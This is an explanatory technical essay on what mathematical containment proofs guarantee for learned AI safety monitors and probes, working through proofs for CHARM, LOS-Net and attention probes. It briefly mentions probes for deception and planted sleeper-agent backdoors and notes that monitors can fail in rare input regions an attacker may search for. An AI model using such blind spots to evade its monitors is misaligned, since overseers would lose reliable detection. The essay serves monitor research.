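# What expressivity proofs do and do not guarantee for learned safety probes

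## What does it mean for one monitor to contain another?

In AI safety, a monitor is a program that scores a language model's inputs, outputs or internal states for an unwanted behaviour, such as inventing facts or helping a user break into a computer network. When the score passes a threshold, the operator can block the reply or send the case to a slower, more careful check. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the first one's inputs and outputs. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small trained classifier that reads the first model's internal states while that model runs.

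Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed their inputs. They used to be clearly less accurate than text monitors, but the gap has narrowed and in some cases reversed. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters that caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test set, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Google DeepMind already runs misuse probes in public versions of its Gemini model, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

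Some recent monitors come with a mathematical proof that they can compute whatever certain older monitors compute. Such a proof does not establish that the new monitor will do at least as well as the old one.

### What a monitor reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom et al., 2025) uses the term "computational traces" for the data a model produces as it processes them. These traces include activations, attention scores and next-token probabilities. Activations are long lists of numbers, one list for each token at every layer, that encode the model's intermediate work on that token. Attention scores are numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how heavily one token draws on another, and each of the model's many attention heads computes its own set. Next-token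 probabilities are the model's output at each step, with one for every token in its vocabulary.

A monitor's ability to distinguish traces depends on how much of each trace it uses. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, give the example of a model that picks a token with probability 0.5. The remaining probability may be on a single other token or spread over dozens. A monitor that looks only at the chosen token's probability cannot distinguish these two very different states of uncertainty.

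The simplest way to turn a trace into a score is to write down a formula. A heuristic monitor is one whose score or features follow a formula chosen by hand, and some heuristic monitors also have a simple trained classifier on top. Min-K%, for example, is a formula for detecting data contamination, which means that the model was trained on a given text, such as an exam question or a copyrighted book. It averages the log probabilities of the K% of tokens in the text to which the model gave the lowest probability. Even the least likely tokens in a memorised text tend to be fairly probable, so a high score counts as evidence of contamination.

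In a learned monitor the designer fixes only the form of the formula, and a training algorithm finds the numbers in it from labelled examples. The standard linear probe, as Kramár and colleagues write it, is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens and $w$ is a list of learned weights. The probe multiplies each activation by the weights to get a score for that token, then averages the token scores. That last step is pooling, the rule that turns many per-token values into one value for a whole text. Here the weights come from data, while the plain average is still a human choice.

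### Function classes and containment

An architecture's function class is the set of all functions from traces to scores that it can produce as its parameters vary. Each setting of the parameters gives one function, so a formula with no adjustable numbers has a class with a single member.

The expressivity of a function class is the range of functions it can compute or approximate. The number of parameters is a poor guide to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the textbook example of two linear layers stacked with nothing nonlinear between them. Together they still compute a linear function, so the second layer adds parameters but no new functions.

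One class contains another if every function in the smaller class can be computed, or approximated as closely as desired, by some member of the larger one. The containment is strict if the larger class also has a function that the smaller one cannot match. Two ways of pooling token scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ show both ideas:

$$\text{plain average: } \tfrac{1}{n}s_1+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n}s_n$$

$$\text{weighted average: } a_1s_1+\dots+a_ns_n, \text{ with } a_i\ge 0 \text{ and } a_1+\dots+a_n=1$$

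A weighted average with every weight set to $1/n$ is the plain average, so the weighted average contains the plain one. The containment is strict because some weighted averages distinguish texts that the plain average does not. For example, two three-token texts with token scores (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both have a plain average of one third, but the weights (0, 0, 1) give them weighted averages of 0 and 1. An attention probe, which computes its weights from the activations using a learned query vector, also contains the plain average, because a query of zero gives all tokens equal weight.

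A general recipe for monitors can contain the linear probe even when a particular monitor built from it does not. Alfano and colleagues describe a recipe with a feature map for each token, an optional block that combines tokens, and a logistic output. If the feature map leaves the activations unchanged and the combining block is omitted, the recipe "reduces to a linear probe". But their finished monitor first rescales each layer's activation vector to a standard size, so an activation and its double produce practically the same features. A plain linear probe gives the double twice the score, and no setting of the finished monitor's parameters can recover that difference. The finished monitor therefore does not contain the plain linear probe, although it was the better detector of the two in their sense of the word, with a learned sequence model in place of a linear readout.

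### Approximation and the universal approximation theorem

Averages are easy to match exactly. Other heuristics involve a ratio, a logarithm or a cut-off, and a network built from sums and simple nonlinear steps will usually only come close to those. How close it can come is the subject of the universal approximation theorem, which dates from the late 1980s. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the version for a neural network with a single hidden layer. Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region $K$, and let $\varepsilon$ be any positive tolerance. Then there exist a number of hidden units $N$ and parameters $a_i, w_i, b_i, c$ such that

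$$\sup_{x\in K}\left|\,f(x)-\left(c+\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\right)\right|<\varepsilon .$$

In words, some network of this form stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere in the region. The function $\sigma$ is fixed and must not be a polynomial. A common choice returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise.

Sutherland (2025) proves a one-dimensional case in a few lines in the lecture notes *Universal Approximation*. The proof covers functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that never change faster than $M$ per unit, and it places steps at intervals of $\varepsilon/M$. At each step, one hidden unit switches on and adds the amount the function has changed since the previous step, so the network's output is a staircase that follows the curve. Between steps the function changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so the staircase is never off by more than $\varepsilon$.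 With $M=2$ and a tolerance of 0.1, twenty units are enough.

In more dimensions, the same idea requires tiling the region with small boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. Twenty boxes along each side make 8,000 in three dimensions and about ten trillion in ten. According to Sutherland, arbitrary continuous functions do need networks that grow exponentially with the dimension, so a different proof would not avoid this growth. Hand-made heuristics are far simpler than arbitrary functions, and a network that matches one may be quite small, but the theorem alone does not give its size.

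The formula above bounds the error only within the region $K$, so the network may do anything outside it. Proofs about monitors have the same kind of restriction, typically a maximum length for the prompt and the response. The formula also bounds the worst error in the region, whereas some results about monitors bound only the average error. Zhao warns that a good approximation on average can still behave badly in regions that have almost no probability. This is a weakness in a safety monitor because an attacker can search for such regions.

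Above all, the theorem proves only that suitable parameters exist. Halverson notes that it leaves open how many neurons a given accuracy requires and how to find the right parameters. The existence of an excellent setting is no evidence that gradient descent, the usual training method, will reach it. Sutherland makes the same point with a deliberately absurd example. Some neural network closely approximates the next bit of a very smart human's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and so does some enormous decision tree, but nobody knows how to get either one from the theorem. Zhao calls the result an "expressive baseline", meaning that the architecture is not fundamentally incapable of the job.

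### From existence to performance

Zhao writes that a trained network is useful only if three conditions hold. The function class must contain or closely approximate a good predictor. The training algorithm must find that predictor or a competitive one. The function it finds must also keep working on new data. A containment proof bears only on the first condition.

Developers test the other two by experiment. They fit the monitor to training data and then score it on test data, which are labelled examples held back from training. The usual summary is AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 50% is chance. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags at the chosen threshold, matters more to an operator. At 1%, a service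 with a million harmless requests a day raises 10,000 false alarms a day. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, therefore measures probes only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

Even careful testing can mislead if the test data resemble the training data more than real traffic does. A difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Less dramatic shifts can also hurt performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one collection of mathematics problems reached an AUROC of only 63.0% on another, with the monitored model unchanged.

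### What the proofs are about

Two of the main containment proofs come from overlapping teams. Frasca and colleagues prove theirs for CHARM, a network that treats tokens as points in a graph and attention scores as the links between them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove theirs for LOS-Net, which reads next-token probabilities. The researchers present both networks, and a third architecture for activations, in a joint blog post, *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*. They argue that simple classifiers on hand-picked fragments of a trace waste most of its information.

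The misbehaviours in question are data contamination and hallucination, where a model produces text that is false or unsupported by its source material. They do not include deception or misuse. Frasca and colleagues mention jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, only as a future application.

The proofs still matter for safety monitoring, since safety probes read the same traces. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, cites earlier work in which probes detected concepts such as honesty and power-seeking, as well as "sleeper agent" behaviour planted as a backdoor. A containment proof concerns functions of a trace and doesn't use the label that the monitor is meant to predict, so it would hold unchanged if someone trained the same architecture to detect deception. However, the contained heuristic may not be as useful for that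 task. A formula that detects hallucinations could be useless against a model that states falsehoods on purpose, and then proving that the monitor can reproduce it would provide little assurance.

Frasca and colleagues claim that CHARM, though general and learnable, "can also provably default to known, hand-crafted heuristics" under assumptions they call mild and reasonable. Their proof shows that certain parameter settings reproduce the heuristics to any desired precision. It does not provide a fallback for when the monitor has learned nothing better, as the word "default" suggests. Training chooses parameters by reducing error on the training examples, and nothing in that procedure favours the heuristics unless a designer adds it.

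The weighted average shows the difference. Suppose that in every harmful training text the telling token comes last, and the scores of the first two tokens are noise. Training will move the weights towards (0, 0, 1), because that lowers the error. With those weights, a harmful text whose telling token comes first, with token scores of (1, 0, 0), gets 0, the lowest possible score. The plain average would give it one third. The trained monitor could have had equal weights, but they gave a higher error on the training data.

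## How is it proved that a graph network contains two attention heuristics?

Frasca and colleagues prove that CHARM contains two published hallucination detectors, Lookback Lens and LLM-Check. Both proofs are mostly constructive, meaning that they give explicit weights that make the network perform the heuristic's arithmetic. They use the universal approximation theorem only for the one step in each heuristic that the network cannot compute exactly, which is a ratio in Lookback Lens and a logarithm in LLM-Check.

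### From attention scores to a graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link some of the nodes. In CHARM, every token of the prompt and response is a node. If the language model has $L$ layers with $H$ attention heads each, token $i$ has $L\cdot H$ attention scores for every earlier token $j$. These scores form a vector $\alpha_{i,j}$, which CHARM uses as the feature of the edge between the two tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each edge feature contains 1,024 scores.

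A token also attends to itself, and those scores, $\alpha_{i,i}$, become the features of its node. The designer can append the token's activations to them. Edges run in one direction only, because a token in this kind of language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Within each head, a token's attention scores over these tokens are positive and sum to 1.

Each edge into a response token also has a mark $p_{i,j}$, which records whether the earlier token $j$ belongs to the prompt or to the response. The designer chooses a threshold $\tau$. CHARM sets attention scores at or below $\tau$ to zero and drops an edge if its score is not above $\tau$ for any head in any layer. Every edge stays when $\tau=0$.

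### The update rule

CHARM is a message-passing network. In each round, every node collects a message from each of its neighbours and uses the messages to update its own list of numbers:

$$h_i^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{up}_t\Big(h_i^{(t)},\ \bigsqcup_{j:(i,j)\in E}\mathrm{msg}_t\big(h_i^{(t)},\,h_j^{(t)},\,x_{(i,j)},\,p_{i,j}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(t)}$ is the list of numbers at node $i$ after $t$ rounds, which starts as the node's features. $E$ is the set of edges, and $x_{(i,j)}$ is the edge feature after thresholding. A small neural network, $\mathrm{msg}_t$, computes one message from the two nodes' lists, the edge feature and the mark. The rule $\bigsqcup$ merges all the messages into one and can be a sum, an average or a maximum. A second small network, $\mathrm{up}_t$, combines the result with the node's old list.

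After the last round, a final network turns each node's list into a score for that node's token. If the task is to score a whole response, a pooling step first merges the nodes.

The merging rule ignores the order of the messages, so it treats a node's neighbours as a multiset, an unordered collection in which items can repeat. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) introduced an analysis of such networks based on which multisets the merging rule maps to the same result. If two different neighbourhoods merge into the same numbers, no later step can distinguish them.

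### Lookback Lens

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) aims to detect contextual hallucinations, where the prompt contains the right facts but the model writes something else. In an example from *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026), the prompt gave a restaurant's opening hours, with Monday closed, but Llama-2-7B wrote that it was open "Monday through Sunday". Chuang and colleagues hypothesised that such errors are related to how much the model attends to the prompt and how much to its own earlier output.

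Their feature compares the two. With tokens numbered from 0 and $n_p$ tokens in the prompt, Frasca and colleagues write it for response token $i$ and a single head as

$$P_i=\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{j=0}^{n_p-1}\alpha_{i,j},\qquad R_i=\frac{1}{i-n_p}\sum_{j=n_p}^{i-1}\alpha_{i,j},\qquad \ell_i=\frac{P_i}{P_i+R_i}.$$

$P_i$ is the average attention per token on the prompt, $R_i$ is the average attention per token on the response so far, and a low ratio $\ell_i$ is a warning sign. What counts as low depends on the lengths of the prompt and response. If a 1,000-token prompt and a ten-token response each receive half of the attention, the averages are 0.0005 and 0.05, and the ratio is about 0.01.

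Each head has one ratio, which makes 1,024 per token in Llama-2-7B. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and train a logistic regression on the averages.

### LLM-Check

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, propose several scores that need no training. The CHARM proof covers one of them, the Attention Score. It starts from the attention matrix of a head, in which row $i$ holds the scores that token $i$ gives to every token. Everything above the diagonal is zero because tokens don't attend to later ones. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the self-attention scores. Averaged over the $H$ heads of a chosen layer $l$, this gives

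$$c^{l}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\log\alpha^{l,h}_{0,0}+\log\alpha^{l,h}_{1,1}+\dots+\log\alpha^{l,h}_{n-1,n-1}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and response together. In practice an average takes the place of the sum in brackets, so that long texts don't get extreme scores merely for being long. For a three-token text and one head with self-attention of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the determinant is 0.125. Its logarithm is −2.08, and the average per token is −0.69.

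The Attention Score's accuracy as a detector depends heavily on the data. With Llama-2-7B, Sriramanan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 72.3% on one set of human-annotated passages and 54.2% on a set of summaries. Even the direction of the score is unsettled. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) associates hallucinations with higher Attention Scores, whereas *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats weak self-attention as the possible sign of hallucination. When Frasca and colleagues tested the score on Mistral-7B, its AUROC was about 65% on mathematics problems but about 40% on WinoBias, a benchmark on bias in resolving what words refer to. An AUROC below 50% means that the score would have done better with its sign reversed. The containment proof holds for either sign, since CHARM's last layer can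 multiply by −1 as easily as by 1, but it doesn't show which sign to use.

### Proposition 1: Lookback Lens

The first proposition is that, given a maximum prompt length, a maximum response length and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, some CHARM approximates each of every response token's Lookback ratios to within $\varepsilon$. This CHARM uses one round of message passing, summation as the merging rule and $\tau=0$.

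The proof begins with the message network, which has to keep attention on the prompt separate from attention on the response. Let $x$ be the attention score on an edge, and let $r$ be 1 if the earlier token belongs to the response and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. With ReLU, the standard nonlinear unit that turns negative inputs into zero, the network computes

$$\text{response channel}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+r-1),\qquad \text{prompt channel}=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+r-1).$$

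For a response token, $x+r-1$ equals $x$, so the whole score goes into the response channel and the prompt channel gets zero. For a prompt token, $x+r-1$ equals $x-1$, which is never positive because attention scores do not exceed 1. The response channel is then zero and the prompt channel gets $x$. The message also includes two marks, one for "prompt" and one for "response". (The appendix of the CHARM paper swaps the two labels in places, but the construction works under either convention if one keeps to it.)

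Take a token that comes after two prompt tokens and two response tokens. In one head, it gives the prompt tokens attention of 0.3 and 0.1, the two response tokens 0.1 each, and itself the remaining 0.4. It receives four messages, and summation adds them up:

| Message from | Prompt mark | Response mark | Prompt channel | Response channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token, score 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
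| Prompt token, score 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Response token, score 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Response token, score 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Summing the marks gives the number of prompt tokens and the number of earlier response tokens, and summing the channels gives the total attention on each group. These four numbers determine the Lookback ratio. The prompt average is 0.4/2 = 0.2, the response average is 0.2/2 = 0.1, and the ratio is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 0.67.

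The network's arithmetic is exact up to this point, but the update network can only approximate the divisions that follow. The ratio is a continuous function of the four numbers as long as its denominator stays away from zero, so the universal approximation theorem guarantees that some network with one hidden layer approximates it to within $\varepsilon$. The full construction uses one copy of this network for each head. For Llama-2-7B, the message network needs 2,050 hidden units, two for the marks and two for each of the 1,024 heads, but the theorem does not specify how many are needed to approximate the ratio.

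#### The self-attention term

The denominator in the formula above, $P_i+R_i$, leaves out the token's attention to itself. If self-attention is close to 1, both averages are close to zero, and tiny changes in them can make the ratio jump. If the token in the example gave itself 0.9997, the prompt 0.0002 and the earlier response 0.0001, the ratio would again be 0.67, but swapping the last two numbers would lower it to 0.33. The closer self-attention gets to 1, the smaller the change that produces this drop, so no single continuous function can match the ratio all the way to that limit.

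The appendix avoids the problem by counting the token itself as part of the response. The update network adds the self-attention score, which is a node feature, to the response total and adds 1 to the response count. The two totals then sum to 1, so they cannot both be close to zero. In the example, the response average becomes (0.2 + 0.4)/3 = 0.2, and the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

This version is also closer to the original Lookback Lens, in which Chuang and colleagues compute the ratio just before the model generates a token, using the attention of the last token it has written. That token is part of the response so far, so the original average includes its self-attention. Including self-attention also avoids a division of zero by zero in the main-text formula at the start of a response, when there are no earlier response tokens to average. *LEMON* sets the response average to 0 in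 that case, which makes the ratio 1.

#### From ratios to a detector

Proposition 1 covers only the ratios, but Lookback Lens also applies a logistic regression to them. CHARM's final network can reproduce that regression for each token, since it is a weighted sum followed by a fixed curve. But small errors in the ratios add up. If each of 1,024 ratios is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the regression weights have an average size of 0.1, the weighted sum can be off by about $102\varepsilon$. To keep that error within 0.01, the ratios must be accurate to about 0.0001. The theorem allows any tolerance, so CHARM still contains Lookback Lens, though with a larger network.

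#### Why the conditions matter

The network gets the token counts by summing its messages. Averaging would lose the counts, because two copies of a number have the same mean as three copies (*Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks*, 2021). *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) proves that graph networks that average their messages are in general less expressive than those that sum them.

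The network doesn't need to sum messages to compute the main-text ratio, though. If CHARM averaged the four messages in the table, the prompt channel would be 0.1 and the prompt mark 0.5, and dividing the first by the second would still give the prompt average of 0.2. The same method works for the response. The version with self-attention is harder to compute from averages, because adding a score to an average requires the number of scores already in it. The published proof avoids these complications by summing.

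The proof's assumption that no threshold removes edges is harder to drop. For example, a token might have 20 prompt tokens and 20 response tokens before it. In one trace, its attention weight is 0.04 on each prompt token and 0.005 on each of those response tokens. In another trace, the two weights are swapped. Its attention to itself is 0.1 in both. The Lookback ratios are 0.89 and 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a threshold of 0.05 deletes all 40 edges in both traces. If every head has the same pattern and CHARM uses only attention as input, the token looks identical in the two graphs, and no choice of weights can give it different scores. The version of CHARM that Frasca and colleagues trained uses such a threshold, and it also averages its messages.

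The limit on length keeps the ratio from becoming too steep. For example, suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens and the ratio includes self-attention. At the first token of the response, the ratio is 1 if all the attention is on the prompt. Moving just 0.00025 of the attention from the prompt to the token itself cuts the ratio to about one half. With a longer prompt, an even smaller shift has the same effect, and without any limit the ratio approaches a sudden jump that no fixed network can match. The proof works with any finite limit, but a higher limit can require a larger network, and the guarantee doesn't cover texts longer than the limit.

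### Proposition 2: LLM-Check

The second proof is simpler because the Attention Score uses only self-attention, which CHARM already has as node features. The message network outputs zero for every edge, so nothing passes between tokens. The update network approximates the logarithm of each self-attention score. Pooling sums the results over all tokens, and the final network averages these sums over the heads of the chosen layer.

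The final network computes that last average exactly by giving each head in the chosen layer a weight of $1/H$ and every other head a weight of zero. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, and a ReLU would turn them into zeros, so the network applies the ReLU to both $z$ and $-z$ for each number $z$ and recovers the original through the identity $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. With other weights, the same network also covers a stronger variant that Frasca and colleagues tested, in which a logistic regression learns each head's weight.

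The proof for LLM-Check doesn't use the graph's edges, so a network that processed each token separately and then pooled the results would also contain LLM-Check. Only the first of the two propositions depends on message passing, so only that one supports treating a trace as a graph.

The proof requires a positive lower limit on attention scores, with any smaller score raised to that limit. The logarithm falls without bound as its input approaches zero, but a network of this kind has bounded outputs on inputs between 0 and 1, so it cannot stay within a fixed tolerance of the logarithm across that whole interval. Frasca and colleagues clipped scores at one millionth when they ran LLM-Check itself, because the computation was otherwise numerically unstable. This makes −13.8 the lowest possible logarithm. CHARM can reproduce the clipped score, which may differ from the original. A token with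 self-attention of $10^{-12}$ would contribute −27.6 to the original score but only −13.8 to the clipped version.

Here, summation pools tokens rather than merging messages. If every token has self-attention of 0.5, the summed log score is −6.9 for a ten-token text and −13.9 for a twenty-token text, but the average is −0.69 for both. A CHARM that pools by averaging therefore loses the text's length and cannot recover the sum.

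The published proposition specifies summation, but the last lines of its proof bound the error of an average. If the approximate logarithm is off by up to $\varepsilon$ per token, the average is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for a text of any length, while the sum over $n$ tokens can be off by $n\varepsilon$. With an error of 0.01 per token, the sum for a 1,000-token text can be off by 10. The result for the summed score therefore needs a maximum length, as Proposition 1 does, and the error per token must be at most the allowed total error divided by that length. For the averaged score, which is what people use, the proof works without a limit on length if CHARM pools by averaging.

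### A trace pair that only CHARM can separate

Both propositions establish containment but leave open whether it is strict. A small change to the worked example settles this.

Suppose the token in the example instead gives the two prompt tokens 0.2 each, rather than 0.3 and 0.1. The prompt average is still 0.2, and the attention on the response and on the token itself is unchanged, so the Lookback ratio and the Attention Score stay the same. If all other heads and tokens also stay the same, any classifier that uses only these features, however large, receives identical inputs for the two traces and must give them identical scores.

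CHARM receives the individual scores before any averaging takes place. Its message network can square each prompt score, and the sums of squares differ:

$$0.3^2+0.1^2=0.10,\qquad 0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08.$$

A ReLU network only approximates squares, but an error below 0.005 per square is small enough to keep the two sums distinct. A single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.25)$ also separates the traces exactly, giving a total of 0.05 for the first and 0 for the second. CHARM's function class is therefore strictly larger than that of either heuristic or of any classifier that combines the two.

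The sum of squares measures how concentrated the attention is. For a given total, it is lowest when all prompt tokens get the same share. The algebra doesn't show whether concentration is related to hallucination, but there is some reason to think that averages discard useful information. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs with Frequency-Aware Attention* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing detectors rely on summaries too coarse to capture fine-grained instability in attention. Its method treats the attention scores as a signal and extracts the rapid variations.

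Rapid variation depends on the order of the scores, which a single round of message passing in CHARM can miss. Attention of (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1) over four prompt tokens alternates at every step, while (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) changes only once. The two differ by a swap of the second and third scores. If those two tokens have the same node features, the messages form the same multiset in both cases, so one round cannot distinguish them. A second round could, at least in the full graph with summation, because after the first round each node can hold a count of the tokens before it. Frasca and colleagues list positional encodings, which would give the network the order directly, among their ideas for future work.

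## Which other monitors contain earlier ones, and how strongly?

CHARM's proofs limit the error on every trace that meets certain conditions on length and attention scores. Other learned monitors contain earlier ones in a stronger or weaker sense. LOS-Net's proof limits only an average error. An attention probe can reproduce plain averaging exactly and come close to taking the maximum. A truncated polynomial classifier contains the linear probe exactly, and its training procedure preserves an already trained linear probe.

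### LOS-Net and gated scores

LOS-Net uses only next-token probabilities. For each token in a text, its input includes the probability the language model gave that token, the token's rank among the alternatives, and the largest probabilities at that step in descending order. A transformer with about a million parameters, far fewer than the language models themselves have, turns this sequence into one score.

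Bar-Shalom and colleagues show that several older heuristics share a form. Each token passes or fails a test, and the tokens that pass contribute to a sum. The name for such a formula is a gated scoring function:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\kappa_i\ge T\right]$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is a confidence value for token $i$, $T$ is a threshold, and $g_i$ is the token's contribution. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The values of $\kappa_i$, $T$ and $g_i$ may all depend on the whole text, so the threshold can adapt to it.

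Min-K%, the contamination heuristic that averages the lowest log probabilities, fits this form. The confidence is $\kappa_i=-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The threshold is minus the $m$-th lowest probability in the text, where $m$ is K% of the number of tokens, rounded up. The contribution is $g_i=\log(p_i)/m$. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.2, and K is 50, then $m=2$ and the threshold is −0.2, so only the tokens with probabilities 0.05 and 0.2 pass. Their logarithms are −3.00 and −1.61, and the score is the average, −2.30.

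The same form covers the mean, minimum and maximum token probability, which people use to detect hallucinations. It also covers Min-K%++, which first standardises each token's log probability using the mean and standard deviation across the vocabulary.

The published formulas assume that no two tokens have the same probability. If two tokens tied for the minimum at 0.05, both would pass the test and the formula would return their sum, 0.1, as the minimum. Ties can occur because a confident model may give several tokens probabilities that a computer rounds to 1. Dividing each contribution by the number of tied tokens corrects the minimum and maximum.

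### What the LOS-Net theorem guarantees

Proposition 4.2 of the LOS-Net paper fixes a maximum text length, a maximum vocabulary size and a closed and bounded region $D$ of inputs. It then considers any gated scoring function $R$ whose ingredients are measurable and whose contributions are integrable, which are mild technical conditions that the heuristics above meet. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, there are parameters $\theta$ for which LOS-Net's output $h_\theta$ satisfies

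$$\int_{D}\left|h_\theta(x)-R(x)\right|\,dx<\varepsilon .$$

Corollary 4.3 applies this to the mean, minimum and maximum probability, Min-K% and Min-K%++. The integral is the L1 distance between the two functions, which equals the average error over $D$ if $D$ has volume 1.

The proof has LOS-Net pass its inputs to the transformer unchanged, so LOS-Net must keep the probabilities of the entire vocabulary. Because a gate jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, the proof first replaces the gated contributions with continuous functions that are close to them on average. It then uses an existing theorem to show that some transformer is close to those functions on average.

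A one-token example shows why the worst error can remain large even when the average error is small. Suppose the score is 1 when the token's probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A continuous substitute could rise in a straight line from 0 at 0.498 to 1 at 0.502. Its average error over all probabilities from 0 to 1 is 0.001, but just beside the threshold it is off by almost one half. A steeper line reduces the average error but not the worst error. The worst error is at least one half for any continuous function, because the function has nearly the same value just below 0.5 as just above it, while the score changes by 1.

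An average bound also permits larger errors than this. A network that is exactly right on 99.9% of the region and off by 1 on the remaining 0.1% has an average error of 0.001. If scores run from 0 to 1, an error of 1 means the network outputs 0 where the correct score is 1, or the reverse.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues state that their result does not generally extend to the worst case, because gated scores can be discontinuous. One such score is the number of tokens with probability below 0.1, which drops by 1 when a token's probability rises from 0.099 to 0.101.

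Min-K%, however, is continuous in the token probabilities. If the probability of the token just outside the lowest K% gradually falls until that token replaces another one in the average, the two probabilities are equal at the moment of the switch, so the average doesn't jump. The mean, minimum and maximum are continuous too. If probabilities have a positive lower limit, which keeps their logarithms bounded, the ordinary universal approximation theorem gives a network that approximates Min-K% as closely as desired, even in the worst case, for texts of a fixed length. That network need not have LOS-Net's architecture, so a worst-case theorem for LOS-Net would need its own proof, but discontinuity wouldn't prevent one.

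### An average over which inputs?

The integral in the theorem weights equal volumes of $D$ equally, however often a language model produces the inputs in them. This causes a more serious problem than the focus on averages does.

The probabilities at each step must sum to 1. With a vocabulary of two tokens, every valid pair, such as (0.7, 0.3), lies on a diagonal line across the unit square. Because a line has no area, a network could be off by 1 everywhere on it, and the integral over the square would still be tiny if the error faded quickly on either side. The same holds for larger vocabularies, where the valid inputs form a slice with no volume. Restricting $D$ to valid inputs doesn't help, because the integral would then be zero for every network.

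Taken literally, the theorem places no limit on the error for inputs that a language model can produce. LOS-Net may well be able to compute Min-K% on those inputs, but this bound does not prove that it can.

It looks feasible to repair the proof by replacing volume with a probability distribution over real traces. Continuous functions can still approximate gated scores on average under that distribution, so the first half of the proof would still hold. The second half would need a theorem that bounds a transformer's worst error on continuous functions, or its average error under the same distribution.

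Even a repaired guarantee would depend on the distribution. Suppose the average error is 0.001 on the training distribution, and all of it comes from a region that holds 0.1% of the training data. If 30% of real traffic falls in that region, the average error on real traffic is 0.3. In general, if real traffic is at most $c$ times as likely as training data to fall in any region, the average error can grow by at most a factor of $c$. In this example, $c$ is at least 300. A worst-case bound like CHARM's doesn't depend on the distribution, as long as the inputs meet its conditions.

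### Attention probes: exact averages and approximate maxima

The containment proof for attention probes takes one line. With activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a learned query vector $q$ and a learned value vector $v$, a probe with one attention head computes

$$f=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,(v\cdot x_j),\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_j}}{e^{q\cdot x_1}+\dots+e^{q\cdot x_n}} .$$

A zero query makes every attention weight $1/n$, so setting $v$ to a linear probe's weights reproduces that probe exactly on every input of any length.

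The same formula can approximate a probe that takes the highest token score. Write $s_j=v\cdot x_j$ for the score of token $j$, and point the query in the same direction as the value vector by setting $q=\beta v$ for a positive number $\beta$. High-scoring tokens then receive more weight, and a larger $\beta$ sharpens the preference. The output never exceeds the maximum score, and it falls short by at most

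$$\max_j s_j-f\ \le\ \frac{\ln n}{\beta}.$$

To see why, let $Z$ be the sum of exponentials in the denominator, so that each score equals $(\ln Z+\ln a_j)/\beta$. Averaging the scores with weights $a_j$ gives $f=(\ln Z-H)/\beta$, where $H$ is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they spread over the tokens. Entropy is at most $\ln n$, and $\ln Z$ is at least $\beta$ times the maximum score, which gives the bound.

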